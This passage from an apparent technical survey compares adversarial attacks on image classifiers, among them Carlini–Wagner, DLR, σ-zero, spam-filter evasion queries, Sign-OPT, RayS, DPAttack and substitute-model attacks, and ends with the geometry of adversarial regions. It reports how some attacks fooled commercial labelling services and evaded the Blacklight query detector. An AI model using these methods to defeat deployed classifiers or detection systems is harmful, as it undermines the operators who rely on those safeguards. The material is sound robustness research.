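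There is no fixed budget, so the attack needs no projection onto a ball. It does need a value for c, which sets how much the label matters relative to distance. Carlini and Wagner find it by a binary search over 20 values, each with up to 10,000 optimisation steps. To keep the pixels valid, they write

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives pixels between 0 and 1.

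They objected that clipping after each step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum between steps, and that clipping inside the loss creates flat regions where the search gets stuck. The first problem did not matter with their preferred loss. For random targets on MNIST, the average ℓ2 change was 3.47 with the tanh change of variables, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* later found 86 statistically significant results on the change of variables, all unfavourable.

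The choice of loss mattered more. Carlini and Wagner compared seven, including these three (for random targets on MNIST, with the tanh formula):

| Loss | Success | Average ℓ2 change when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| Targeted cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Difference of probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |

The last average is low because it leaves out the images on which the attack failed, which were probably the harder ones.

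Their explanation is that the target's probability hardly changes near the starting image and then rises steeply. c has to be very large for the search to move at all, and it averaged a million for one of the losses based on probabilities. Once the probability starts to rise, distance has almost no effect on the search because c is so large.

The chain-rule weights don't support Carlini and Wagner's use of the same explanation for cross-entropy. If the network is almost certain of class A, targeted cross-entropy gives A a weight near 1 and the target class T a weight near −1, as the difference of logits does. Cross-entropy more likely produces larger changes because it keeps falling as confidence in T rises, even after the label has changed.

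The ℓ∞ version of the attack needed another adjustment because the ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient doesn't limit other changes that are almost as large. The search shrank the change to one feature while the change to another grew, and then the reverse. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fall below it.

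### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change any predicted label, but it can greatly change the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. With logits (2, 1, 0), where class 1 is correct, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is −0.33. With logits (20, 10, 0), it is about −0.00005. Using the difference of logits as the loss avoids this saturation, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits.

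Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020):

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Both sets of logits above give −0.5. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the label is right and is positive only when it is wrong. The attacker maximises it within a fixed budget, using projected steps as in PGD. It is one of the losses in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for testing defences.

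For the targeted version, Croce and Hein replace the strongest wrong class with the target and replace z₍₃₎ in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without the second change, the loss could have zero gradient. In the worked example, T has the third-largest logit, so the fraction would be −(z_A − z_T)/(z_A − z_T) = −1 at every nearby input. The targeted version needs at least four classes, one more than the untargeted version.

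Suppose that A is the true class in the worked example and any error will do. The three losses then weight the same Jacobian as follows:

| Loss to maximise | Weights on A, B, T | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | (1.6, −0.3, −0.4) |
| Difference of logits | −1, 1, 0 | (5, −1.5, −2) |
| DLR | −0.18, 0.51, −0.33 | (0.58, −0.77, −1.03) |

The three gradients have the same signs, so an ℓ∞ step would be identical for all three losses. But an attacker who may change only one feature would choose feature 1 under the first two losses and feature 3 under DLR. If the rates of change stayed constant, raising feature 1 by 0.25 would be enough to make B the predicted class, while feature 3 would have to fall by 0.63. The DLR gradient understates the effect of feature 1 because raising it also brings T closer to A, which shrinks the loss's denominator.

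Experiments also show that no loss is always best. *SDM* reports these success rates against a ResNet-34, a common image network, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The columns are four ways of training the network to resist attacks:

| Attack | VAT | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% | 46.91% | 45.10% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 56.28% | 53.70% | 50.63% | 49.28% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 52.92% | 51.04% |

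On the MART network, the Carlini–Wagner attack, restricted to the same budget, had a success rate about five percentage points higher than PGD's. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, PGD did better on that network, succeeding on 60.42% of the images compared with 48.60% for Carlini–Wagner.

### Were Jacobian methods more powerful?

Papernot and colleagues claim that their approach is "much more powerful" than gradient descent, which is true in one narrow sense. An attacker who has the Jacobian can compute the gradient of any loss on the outputs, but cannot recover the Jacobian from one loss gradient. But using each logit as a loss, an attacker who can compute loss gradients can obtain the whole Jacobian with one backward pass per class. This takes more computing time but no more access to the network.

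They also argued that the Jacobian gives attackers more control over the goal. This was a reasonable point against attacks that reused the training loss, but an attacker can write a loss for almost any goal, as Carlini and Wagner did.

Any remaining advantage of JSMA would have to be smaller changes or more successes, but direct comparisons under ℓ0, the norm it was designed for, favour attacks that use the gradient of a loss. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST, against 56 for the logit version of JSMA and 45 for the probability version. It uses the loss gradient to estimate how much each pixel's change contributed. However, it was 2 to 10 times slower than an optimised JSMA.

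### 576 attacks built from parts

Comparing two complete attacks doesn't show which component made the difference. Ryan Sheatsley and colleagues, among them Patrick McDaniel, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, addressed this in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* by splitting well-known attacks into interchangeable parts:

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini–Wagner, DLR, none |
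| Saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's, none |
| Norm | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
| Random start | Yes, no |
| Change of variables | Yes, no |
| Optimiser | Four kinds |

The combinations give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, 192 for each norm. Of the 576, 568 were new.

On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues ranked the attacks by the budget they needed to push a network's accuracy below 1%. JSMA came about 30th of the 192 ℓ0 attacks (the paper gives both 30th and 32nd), with a normalised budget of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the best. Only about a third of the ℓ0 attacks reached the threshold, so JSMA was better than most, but replacing its saliency map with DeepFool's, or removing the map, almost always helped. The best attack uses the DLR loss and no saliency map.

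They tested a modified version of the original map, without the target class or the distinction between increasing and decreasing a feature, so the result is weaker evidence about the targeted attack of 2015.

The study doesn't show that losses beat Jacobians in general either. The best ℓ∞ attack combined cross-entropy with DeepFool's map, which uses separate rows of the Jacobian, though it needed only 8% less budget than the best established attack. Across all the datasets and norms, using no loss did better in 224 of 472 significant comparisons between losses, cross-entropy in 161 and Carlini–Wagner in 87. But an attack with "no loss" uses the logit of the true class instead, so without a saliency map it follows the gradient of that logit, which is itself a very simple loss.

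The 1% threshold is also a crude criterion. DeepFool reduced accuracy almost immediately with very small changes, but it counted as a failure because accuracy never fell below 1%. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore also compared each attack with a Pareto Ensemble Attack, which uses whichever of the 576 attacks lowers accuracy the most at each budget. If one attack lowers accuracy to 60% at a small budget and 20% at a larger one, and another lowers it to 50% and 30%, the ensemble lowers it to 50% and 20%. The area between an attack's accuracy curve and the ensemble's measures how far the attack falls short over the whole range of budgets. This measure doesn't account for adversarial inputs that all 576 attacks miss.

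No single attack matched the ensemble in every setting, and the attacks' rankings often changed with the network. For one ℓ2 setting on MNIST, the ten best attacks on an undefended network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a defended one. On defended CIFAR-10 networks, the cross-entropy loss beat the DLR loss in 96% of comparisons, although the best ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks on undefended MNIST networks had used DLR.

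### A sparse attack that follows a loss

The ℓ0 norm is awkward for gradient methods because it counts changed features and so has no useful slope. JSMA avoids the problem by choosing features greedily. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

An unchanged feature adds 0 to this sum, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and a change of 0.3 adds 0.99. The attack divides the sum by the number of features, then adds a second term, which is the amount by which the true class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes, or zero if it doesn't. It uses the gradient of this total to reduce it. Once the classifier mislabels the input, the second term is zero and the attack only tries to change fewer features. If the label becomes correct again, the second term becomes positive again. Unlike the Carlini–Wagner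 attack, this attack doesn't have to search for a weight c.

Each of its 1,000 iterations works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and scale it so that the steepest slope has size 1.
2. Take a step and clip the features to the valid range.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold back to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold slightly if the label is wrong, and lower it if the label is right.

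The third step is necessary because the smooth count alone leaves tiny changes in almost every feature. Unlike JSMA, the attack can also restore a feature that is no longer useful.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other sparse attacks, including FMN, which is fast, and BBadv, which is slow but accurate and starts from an input that the network already misclassifies. The table gives the median number of changed features, counting each colour channel separately, with the average time per image in brackets.

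| Network | σ-zero | BBadv | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, defended | 16 (0.3 s) | 19 (0.8 s) | 29 (0.2 s) |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 11 (0.7 s) | 16 (4.7 s) | 26 (0.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 changes | 32 (0.4 s) | 34 (5.3 s) | 52 (0.2 s) |
| ImageNet, undefended | 5 (1.2 s) | 7 (232 s) | 12 (0.7 s) |
| ImageNet, defended | 23 (5.7 s) | 31 (178 s) | 58 (4.3 s) |

All three attacks eventually fooled these networks on every image, but σ-zero did so with the fewest changes. Attacks designed for a fixed budget came closer to matching σ-zero, and one did slightly better on another CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 changes. With 50 changed features, it fooled that network on 84.6% of the images, compared with 82.7% for σ-zero.

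These numbers cannot be compared with JSMA's targeted results, because the main comparison doesn't include JSMA and any wrong class counts as a success for σ-zero. The numbers do show that following the gradient of a single loss works well under ℓ0, even on ImageNet.

### Networks trained to produce adversarial inputs

Papernot and colleagues' phrase "direct mapping" better describes a different kind of attack, in which a second neural network takes an image and outputs an adversarial version in one pass. Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer trained such networks in 2017. AdvGAN, from 2018, adds another network trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones, which pushes the network that generates them towards realistic images.

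The generator's training loss rewards it for fooling the classifier and for staying close to the original image. To adjust one of the generator's weights v, training again uses the chain rule:

∂L/∂v = Σᵢ (∂L/∂x′ᵢ)(∂x′ᵢ/∂v)

Attacks that train a generator use the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's input, as FGSM and PGD do, but they need it only during training. Afterwards, the generator can attack new images without computing derivatives, whereas JSMA needs them at every step.

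A trained generator is fast, but it normally produces one output per image and cannot correct a failure, whereas PGD can take more steps or restart. The generator's success also depends on how well it has learned to approximate a good attack. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* addresses this problem, using the gradient flow described earlier to define the attack that the network should approximate. A generator may fail on an image simply because it was poorly trained, so its failures are weaker evidence of robustness than those of a well-run iterative attack.

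## Attacks that see only the classifier's answers

An attacker without a model's weights can still submit inputs and use the answers, which may be a score for every class or only the predicted label. The type of answer affects how many queries the attacker needs to find a member of the adversarial set, but it doesn't change the set.

### The cheapest message that gets past a filter

The theory predates the attacks on deep networks. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, consider a spammer who sends test messages to an account behind a spam filter and sees which ones arrive. The spammer has one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and an ideal message xᴬ. The goal is to find the cheapest message that gets through, where the cost of a message x is

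a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᴬ|

and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. This is the smallest-change problem with a weighted ℓ1 distance, and the attacker has to solve it from labels alone. Lowd and Meek count the problem as tractable if the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two messages.

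For a linear filter with continuous features, their method has four steps:

1. Turn the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message lies almost on the decision boundary.
3. From there, change each of the other features until the label flips again. A feature that needs only a small change has a large weight.
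4. Go back to xᴬ and change only the feature with the largest ratio of weight to cost.

The result costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, where ε is a margin of error, not a budget, and the attacker can set it to any value above zero. Changing a single feature is enough because, in a linear function, every other feature has less effect for the same cost.

Features that are only present or absent, such as words, are harder. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method exists. Yet when every change counts equally, a simple search finds an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes from xᴬ. It starts from a message already known to be accepted and lists its differences from xᴬ. It then removes a difference or replaces two with one, as long as the message is still accepted, and stops when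 neither is possible.

They tested this search on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list:

| Filter | Words the attacker could change | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 25,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
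| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 10,000 |

The median cost was within 17% of the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered. A real spammer would also struggle to send 10,000 test messages unnoticed.

Without some assumption about the classifier, there is no such guarantee. If a filter accepts exactly two messages and the attacker knows only the one less desirable to them, they can find the other only by a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

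### When one class is convex

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) doesn't require the classifier to be linear. It assumes only that one of the two decision regions is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The attacker searches directly for an input that evades the classifier and is close to the one they want to use, without first reconstructing the classifier.

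Suppose the blocked region is convex and the cost is an ℓ1 distance from xᴬ. With n features, the ℓ1 ball of radius C around xᴬ has 2n corners, each of which differs from xᴬ in one feature. The attacker submits all the corners. If the filter blocks every corner, it blocks the whole ball by convexity, so any accepted input has a cost above C. If the filter accepts a corner, the attacker has an input with cost C. Either result tightens a bound on the minimum cost, and the attacker can then try a new radius between the bounds.

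For example, suppose the minimum cost lies between 1 and 1,024 and the attacker wants to get within 10% of it. Each round uses the geometric mean of the two bounds as the radius, so seven rounds are enough. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 features, this takes at most 7 × 6,144 = 43,008 queries. Nelson and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least n queries in the worst case, which is 3,072 here.

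The problem is harder if the accepted region is the convex one, as with a detector that accepts everything inside a sphere, because the ball can then overlap that region without any corner of the ball lying in it. Nelson and colleagues instead use random walks inside the accepted region. The number of queries grows polynomially, roughly as n⁵, but is still about 10¹⁷ for 3,072 features.

The number of queries needed also depends on the norm. When the blocked region is convex, finding a nearly minimal ℓ2 change can take exponentially many queries. The corners of an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 enclose an ℓ2 ball of radius 1/√n and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/n, where n is the number of features. With 3,072 features, the ℓ2 radius is about 1/55. Finding that all the corners are blocked therefore rules out only much smaller changes under these norms.

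These guarantees don't apply to deep image classifiers, whose decision regions need not be convex. The guarantees also require that the attacker can submit any point, but the corners of an ℓ1 ball with a radius above 1 aren't valid images.

### Estimating derivatives from scores

An attacker who sees the class scores can estimate the slope of a loss by moving one feature up and then down by a small amount h:

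∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where eᵢ is 1 for feature i and 0 for every other feature. This takes two queries per feature, so one gradient of a 3,072-feature image takes 6,144 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take 122,880. A 224 × 224 colour image needs 301,056 queries for a single gradient.

The same queries also give the whole Jacobian, because every answer contains the scores of all the classes. For example, the small network from the section on Jacobian-based attacks has logits 1.5 and −1.5 at (1, 0.5). Raising x₁ by 0.01 gives 1.52 and −1.52, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 1.48 and −1.48. The estimated slopes are 2 and −2, the same entries that the chain rule gave. JSMA and DeepFool can therefore run on scores alone, but they need many queries to do so.

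Whether the scores are logits or probabilities makes little difference, since log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. Rounding matters more, because if a service reports probabilities to two decimal places, a small step may not change the answer.

Random directions are cheaper than single features. The attacker picks q directions u₁, …, u_q of length 1, measures the slope along each, and adds them up:

estimate = Σₖ ((L(x + h·uₖ) − L(x)) / h) · uₖ

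This takes q + 1 queries. The usual measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the random directions are perpendicular to one another, the cosine is typically about √(q/n). With 200 directions and 3,072 features, this is about 0.26. A short step along this estimate raises the loss about a quarter as much as a step of the same ℓ2 length along the true gradient, but the estimate takes only 3% as many queries.

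### Random search without derivatives

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) searches at random instead of estimating slopes. According to *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), the attack tries to raise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. At each step, it changes the pixels in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the loss rises. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) adds that the squares shrink on a fixed schedule and that every change uses the full budget.

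Both choices suit the problem. Many image networks apply small square filters, so they respond strongly to square patterns. Under ℓ∞, the worst change to a linear function moves every feature by the whole budget, as in FGSM, so a search limited to full-size changes loses little.

On ImageNet, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the previous best ℓ∞ attack when any wrong class counted as a success. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that on standard benchmarks it can also beat attacks that use the model's gradients. Because it doesn't need gradients, it also works on models whose gradients are useless, which makes it a helpful check on gradient attacks.

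### The distance to the boundary along a ray

A single label says nothing about how close an input is to the boundary. Many label-only attacks get around this by measuring distances. For a direction θ, let

g(θ) = inf { λ > 0 : f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y }

g(θ) is the distance from x to the first error in the direction θ. The smallest value of g over all directions is r(x), the size of the smallest harmful change. For a targeted attack, g(θ) is instead the smallest λ > 0 for which f(x + λθ/‖θ‖) = t. Unlike the label, g usually changes gradually as the direction changes, so the attacker can minimise it step by step.

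To measure g, the attacker needs one point on the ray with a wrong label. The label at the midpoint between that point and x shows which half contains a crossing, and the attacker repeats the test on that half. Ten halvings locate a crossing to within 1/1,024 of the original interval.

The search may not find the first crossing. Suppose the label is wrong between 0.2 and 0.3 and again from 0.6 onwards, and the attacker starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The label at 0.5 is right, so the search moves to the upper half and ends at 0.6. The attacker still has an adversarial input, but overestimates g by a factor of three.

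### Four ways to search over directions

The Boundary Attack of 2018 starts from an input that the classifier mislabels and takes random steps along the decision boundary, moving closer to the original image whenever the label stays wrong. It needs many queries because it uses no information from past ones beyond its current position.

HopSkipJump makes better use of the labels by using them to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Starting from a point on the boundary, it shifts the point in many random directions, submits the resulting inputs, and combines the directions according to which side of the boundary each input fell on. It then steps in the estimated direction, further into the wrong region, and returns to the boundary by bisection towards the original image.

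Sign-OPT minimises g. Measuring g would take about ten queries per trial direction, so the attack checks only whether g rises or falls. It turns θ slightly, to θ + σu for a random direction u, and submits the point in the new direction at the old distance g(θ). If the label there is wrong, the boundary is now closer and the sign is −1. If the label is right, the boundary is further away and the sign is +1. The attack multiplies each u by its sign, adds up the results (typically 200 of them), and moves θ in the direction opposite to the sum.

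For example, suppose there are two features, x is (0, 0), the label is wrong wherever the first feature is at least 1, and θ points along the diagonal. The boundary in that direction is at (1, 1), a distance of 1.41 from x. Turning θ slightly towards the first axis moves this point to (1.06, 0.93), where the label is wrong, while turning it towards the second axis moves it to (0.93, 1.06), where the label is right. The attack therefore turns θ towards the first axis, along which the boundary is only 1 away.

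Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, say that using only signs significantly reduces the accuracy of the estimate. By their formula, the cosine with the true gradient is about

√(2q / πn)

when q is much smaller than n. For 200 directions and 3,072 features, this is 0.20, compared with 0.26 if the attacker knew the exact slopes. But exact slopes need bisection, and 200 queries would then cover only about 20 directions, for a cosine of 0.08. The signs are a good bargain. The estimate is poor mainly because 200 directions are few in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

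RayS searches only directions in which every feature moves by the same amount, up or down, and does not estimate gradients. It starts with every feature moving up, flips the sign of half the features, and keeps the flip if the boundary is closer in the new direction. After trying both halves, it tries quarters, then eighths. With 3,072 features, it reaches single features in the twelfth round. For a linear classifier under ℓ∞, the best such direction is the sign of the loss gradient, so RayS is in effect searching for the FGSM step. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that RayS approaches that step if each round picks a nearly optimal block of features.

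The best attack depends on the norm and the goal. In Liu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, RayS succeeded on 89.5% of images within 1,000 queries and HopSkipJump on 20.5%. But RayS starts by moving every pixel up, which works poorly when the attacker needs one particular wrong class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both attacks with target classes on 1,000 ImageNet images. RayS failed on all of them, while HopSkipJump succeeded on 35.5%.

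### Gains since late 2025

Sign-OPT descends using only its latest estimate. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum, which carries part of earlier steps forward and estimates the gradient at the point where the search is heading. They also tested a version that draws its random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions instead of the full image space. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance reached after 10,000 queries on 1,000 ImageNet images:

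| Attack | Inception-v4, any wrong class | Swin, any wrong class | Swin, target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 10.64 | 21.73 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 25.27 |
| With momentum | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.99 |
| With momentum and fewer dimensions | 3.92 | 3.99 | 8.31 |

Momentum halved the distance for targeted attacks on the Swin network but made the result slightly worse on Inception-v4. Reducing the dimensions helped in all three columns. This fits the formula for the cosine, which doubles when n is divided by four, if the smaller space still contains most of the gradient. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version with momentum converges faster than Sign-OPT, but the proof assumes that g is convex, which nobody has shown for real networks.

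Liu and colleagues improved the starting direction. Their DPAttack adds random noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the image itself, which takes no queries, and uses the sign of the resulting change to each pixel. On a ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary in this direction was 0.078, compared with 0.518 for the starting direction of RayS. The attack then flips blocks that follow the pattern of the starting direction instead of cutting across it. These are the success rates on 200 ImageNet images with a budget of 0.05, where ADBA is an earlier improvement on RayS:

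| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last three attacks all eventually found an adversarial input within the budget for every image, so DPAttack's advantage is speed. That advantage almost disappears on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, where DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% of images with 1,000 queries and RayS on 20.5%, a difference of one image in 200. On a defended ImageNet network, the rates were 48.5% and 44.5%.

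Using few queries matters most against services that charge for queries or watch for attacks. Liu and colleagues tested four commercial image-labelling services with the same budget. On Google's, DPAttack succeeded on every image with a median of 21 queries, and ADBA succeeded on 53%. They also tested Blacklight, a defence that looks for series of very similar queries, and found that it detected every HopSkipJump and RayS attack. A version of DPAttack that adds random noise to each query was never detected and succeeded on 43% of the images within 100 queries.

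Targeted attacks remain much harder. GuidedRay, from September 2026, takes an image of the target class and rotates, crops or recolours it. The signs of the pixel differences between the result and the image under attack give a search direction, and one query tests whether that direction leads to the target class. Once a direction passes, the attack continues like RayS. On ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues found that 10.1% of directions based on an image of the target class reached that class, compared with 0.5% of those based on other images.

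The table gives success rates within 5,000 queries, and its last column is for a network trained on adversarial inputs. Bounce is another attack that estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% | 1.3% |
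| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% | 5.7% |

The ℓ∞ budget was 0.03 for the CIFAR networks but 0.2 for ImageNet. The ImageNet budget is more than six times the usual 8/255, so the ImageNet results are weak evidence about small changes. With 30 images of the target class instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4%.

### Attacking a substitute

An attacker can also train a copy of the classifier and attack that, as Biggio and colleagues did with PDF files. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues showed how to do this with very little data. The attacker starts with a small set of inputs, labels them using the target's answers, and trains a substitute on them. The attacker then adds a copy of each input, using the substitute's Jacobian to move it in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, labels the new inputs the same way, and trains again. Each round doubles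 the set, so 100 inputs become 6,400 after six rounds.

Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can run FGSM, JSMA or any other gradient attack on it and submit the result to the target, using one query per attempt. These attacks often work because different networks tend to share adversarial directions, but success on the substitute doesn't guarantee success on the target.

Recent attacks combine the two approaches by using substitutes to guide the queries. Ma and colleagues compute the gradient of the boundary distance on an existing substitute, then combine it with random directions. Sign-OPT's method would give the substitute's gradient the same weight as each of the 199 random directions, so even if that gradient were exactly right, the cosine with the true gradient would fall from 1 to 0.07. Ma and colleagues' Prior-OPT instead measures how fast the distance actually changes along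 the substitute's gradient and weights it accordingly. When the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.3, their formula gives a combined cosine of about 0.36, compared with 0.20 for Sign-OPT.

On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT reached an average ℓ2 distance of 18.1 after 2,000 queries with one substitute and 13.4 with two, compared with 48.2 for Sign-OPT. A substitute can also make the attack less effective. In targeted attacks on the same network with 20,000 queries, Xu and colleagues report distances of 19.8 for Prior-OPT with one substitute and 16.3 for Sign-OPT.

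Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They counted an attack as successful if the ℓ2 distance fell below a fixed threshold. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images and their momentum attack on 30.7%. Adding two substitutes raised the momentum attack's success rate to 78.8%, a much larger gain than momentum alone had given over Sign-OPT.

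### What an answer reveals about the adversarial set

An attacker who knows the correct label y can tell from each answer whether the submitted input belongs to the adversarial set. If the answer includes scores, the attacker can also see how far each class is from being predicted, which helps even when an attempt fails.

| Available answer | What one query reveals | Cost for 3,072 features |
|---|---|---|
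| Class scores | Whether the input is adversarial, and the gap between the classes | 6,144 queries for every slope, or 201 for a gradient estimate with cosine 0.26 |
| Label only | Whether the input is adversarial | About 10 queries for one boundary distance, then 200 for a gradient estimate with cosine 0.20 |
| Label, with a substitute | Whether the substitute's adversarial input also works on the target | One query per attempt, after thousands to train the substitute |

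A single success proves that the adversarial set is nonempty. Under the convexity assumption, 2n labels are enough to prove that the set is empty for an ℓ1 ball. Without such an assumption, an error could lie at any point the attacker hasn't tried, and there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ allowed images even if each of the 3,072 features may change by at most one brightness level.

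## Size and shape of the adversarial set

A successful attack doesn't show whether the error is an isolated point or part of a large region. Later measurements contradict the 2013 suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial inputs lie in small, isolated pockets.

Under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget, a nonempty adversarial set has as many dimensions, in the ordinary sense, as the input space, unless it consists only of exact ties. Small changes to an input change a network's logits only slightly, so if a wrong class has the highest logit at one point, it also has the highest logit at every point close enough, and the set contains a small ball. Some researchers report a dimension of 25 or 44, but they are measuring a different quantity, usually the number of perpendicular directions in which a change of limited length causes an error.

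### Counting directions with a linear approximation

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, so that a small change r raises the loss by about g·r. Suppose that an error requires a rise of γ and that the ℓ2 budget is ε. A change that uses the whole budget then succeeds if the cosine of its angle with the gradient is at least

α = γ / (ε‖g‖₂)

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) proves that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so k such directions require kα² ≤ 1. For α = 0.2, the maximum is 25, reached when each direction has a cosine of exactly 0.2 with the gradient.

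In this approximation, γ/‖g‖₂ is the length of the shortest successful change, so α is the ratio of that length to the budget. (The paper prints the inverse ratio, but its constraints give this version.) An attacker with five times the minimum budget therefore has up to 25 perpendicular directions to choose from, and doubling the budget quadruples that number.

Tramèr and colleagues built such directions for MNIST images and tested each one on a network, with an ℓ2 budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if the change is even. They then tested the successful changes on a second network. They also mixed the directions at random and tested the results on both networks:

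| Type of network | Directions that fool the first | Directions that also fool the second | Random mixtures that fool the first | Random mixtures that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable images, more than 200 directions produced errors. Mixtures of these directions also had high success rates, which shows that the errors fill much of the space between them.

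The overlap between networks helps explain why attacks on a substitute model often work on the target. On average, the boundary of an undefended MNIST network lay 1.64 from the image in the direction of the attack, and the boundary of a second network was only 0.32 from the first. When the second network was also trained on attacked images (adversarial training), the gap was 0.63. A change of length 5 still easily crosses both boundaries. But the overlap isn't inevitable, since Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a variant of MNIST on which attacks did not carry over between linear and quadratic classifiers.

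By the linear formula, a flat boundary at a distance of 1.64 allows only nine directions, so an average of 44 on a similar network is surprisingly high. A few very vulnerable images may account for part of the difference. The method is also flawed because the attack clipped the pixels to their valid range after choosing the directions, which changes the angles between them. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of clipped changes was exactly perpendicular. The results still show that many different changes work, but 44 and 25 aren't reliable counts of independent directions.

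### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues avoided clipping by making the valid range a constraint of the search. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, they looked for the shortest change that alters the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They found 50 directions for every image and stopped there only to save computing time.

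This test is harder than the previous one. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the first change would point directly at it, and any direction perpendicular to that change would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundaries around an image, so the search would end after at most nine directions, apart from the effect of the pixel limits. Finding 50 is good evidence that the boundaries of these networks curve around the image.

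The accuracy figures in the paper imply the following counts for two ResNet-50 networks, one of them trained on images with ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5. Each entry is the number of images, out of 100, for which a change of the given length in that direction causes an error:
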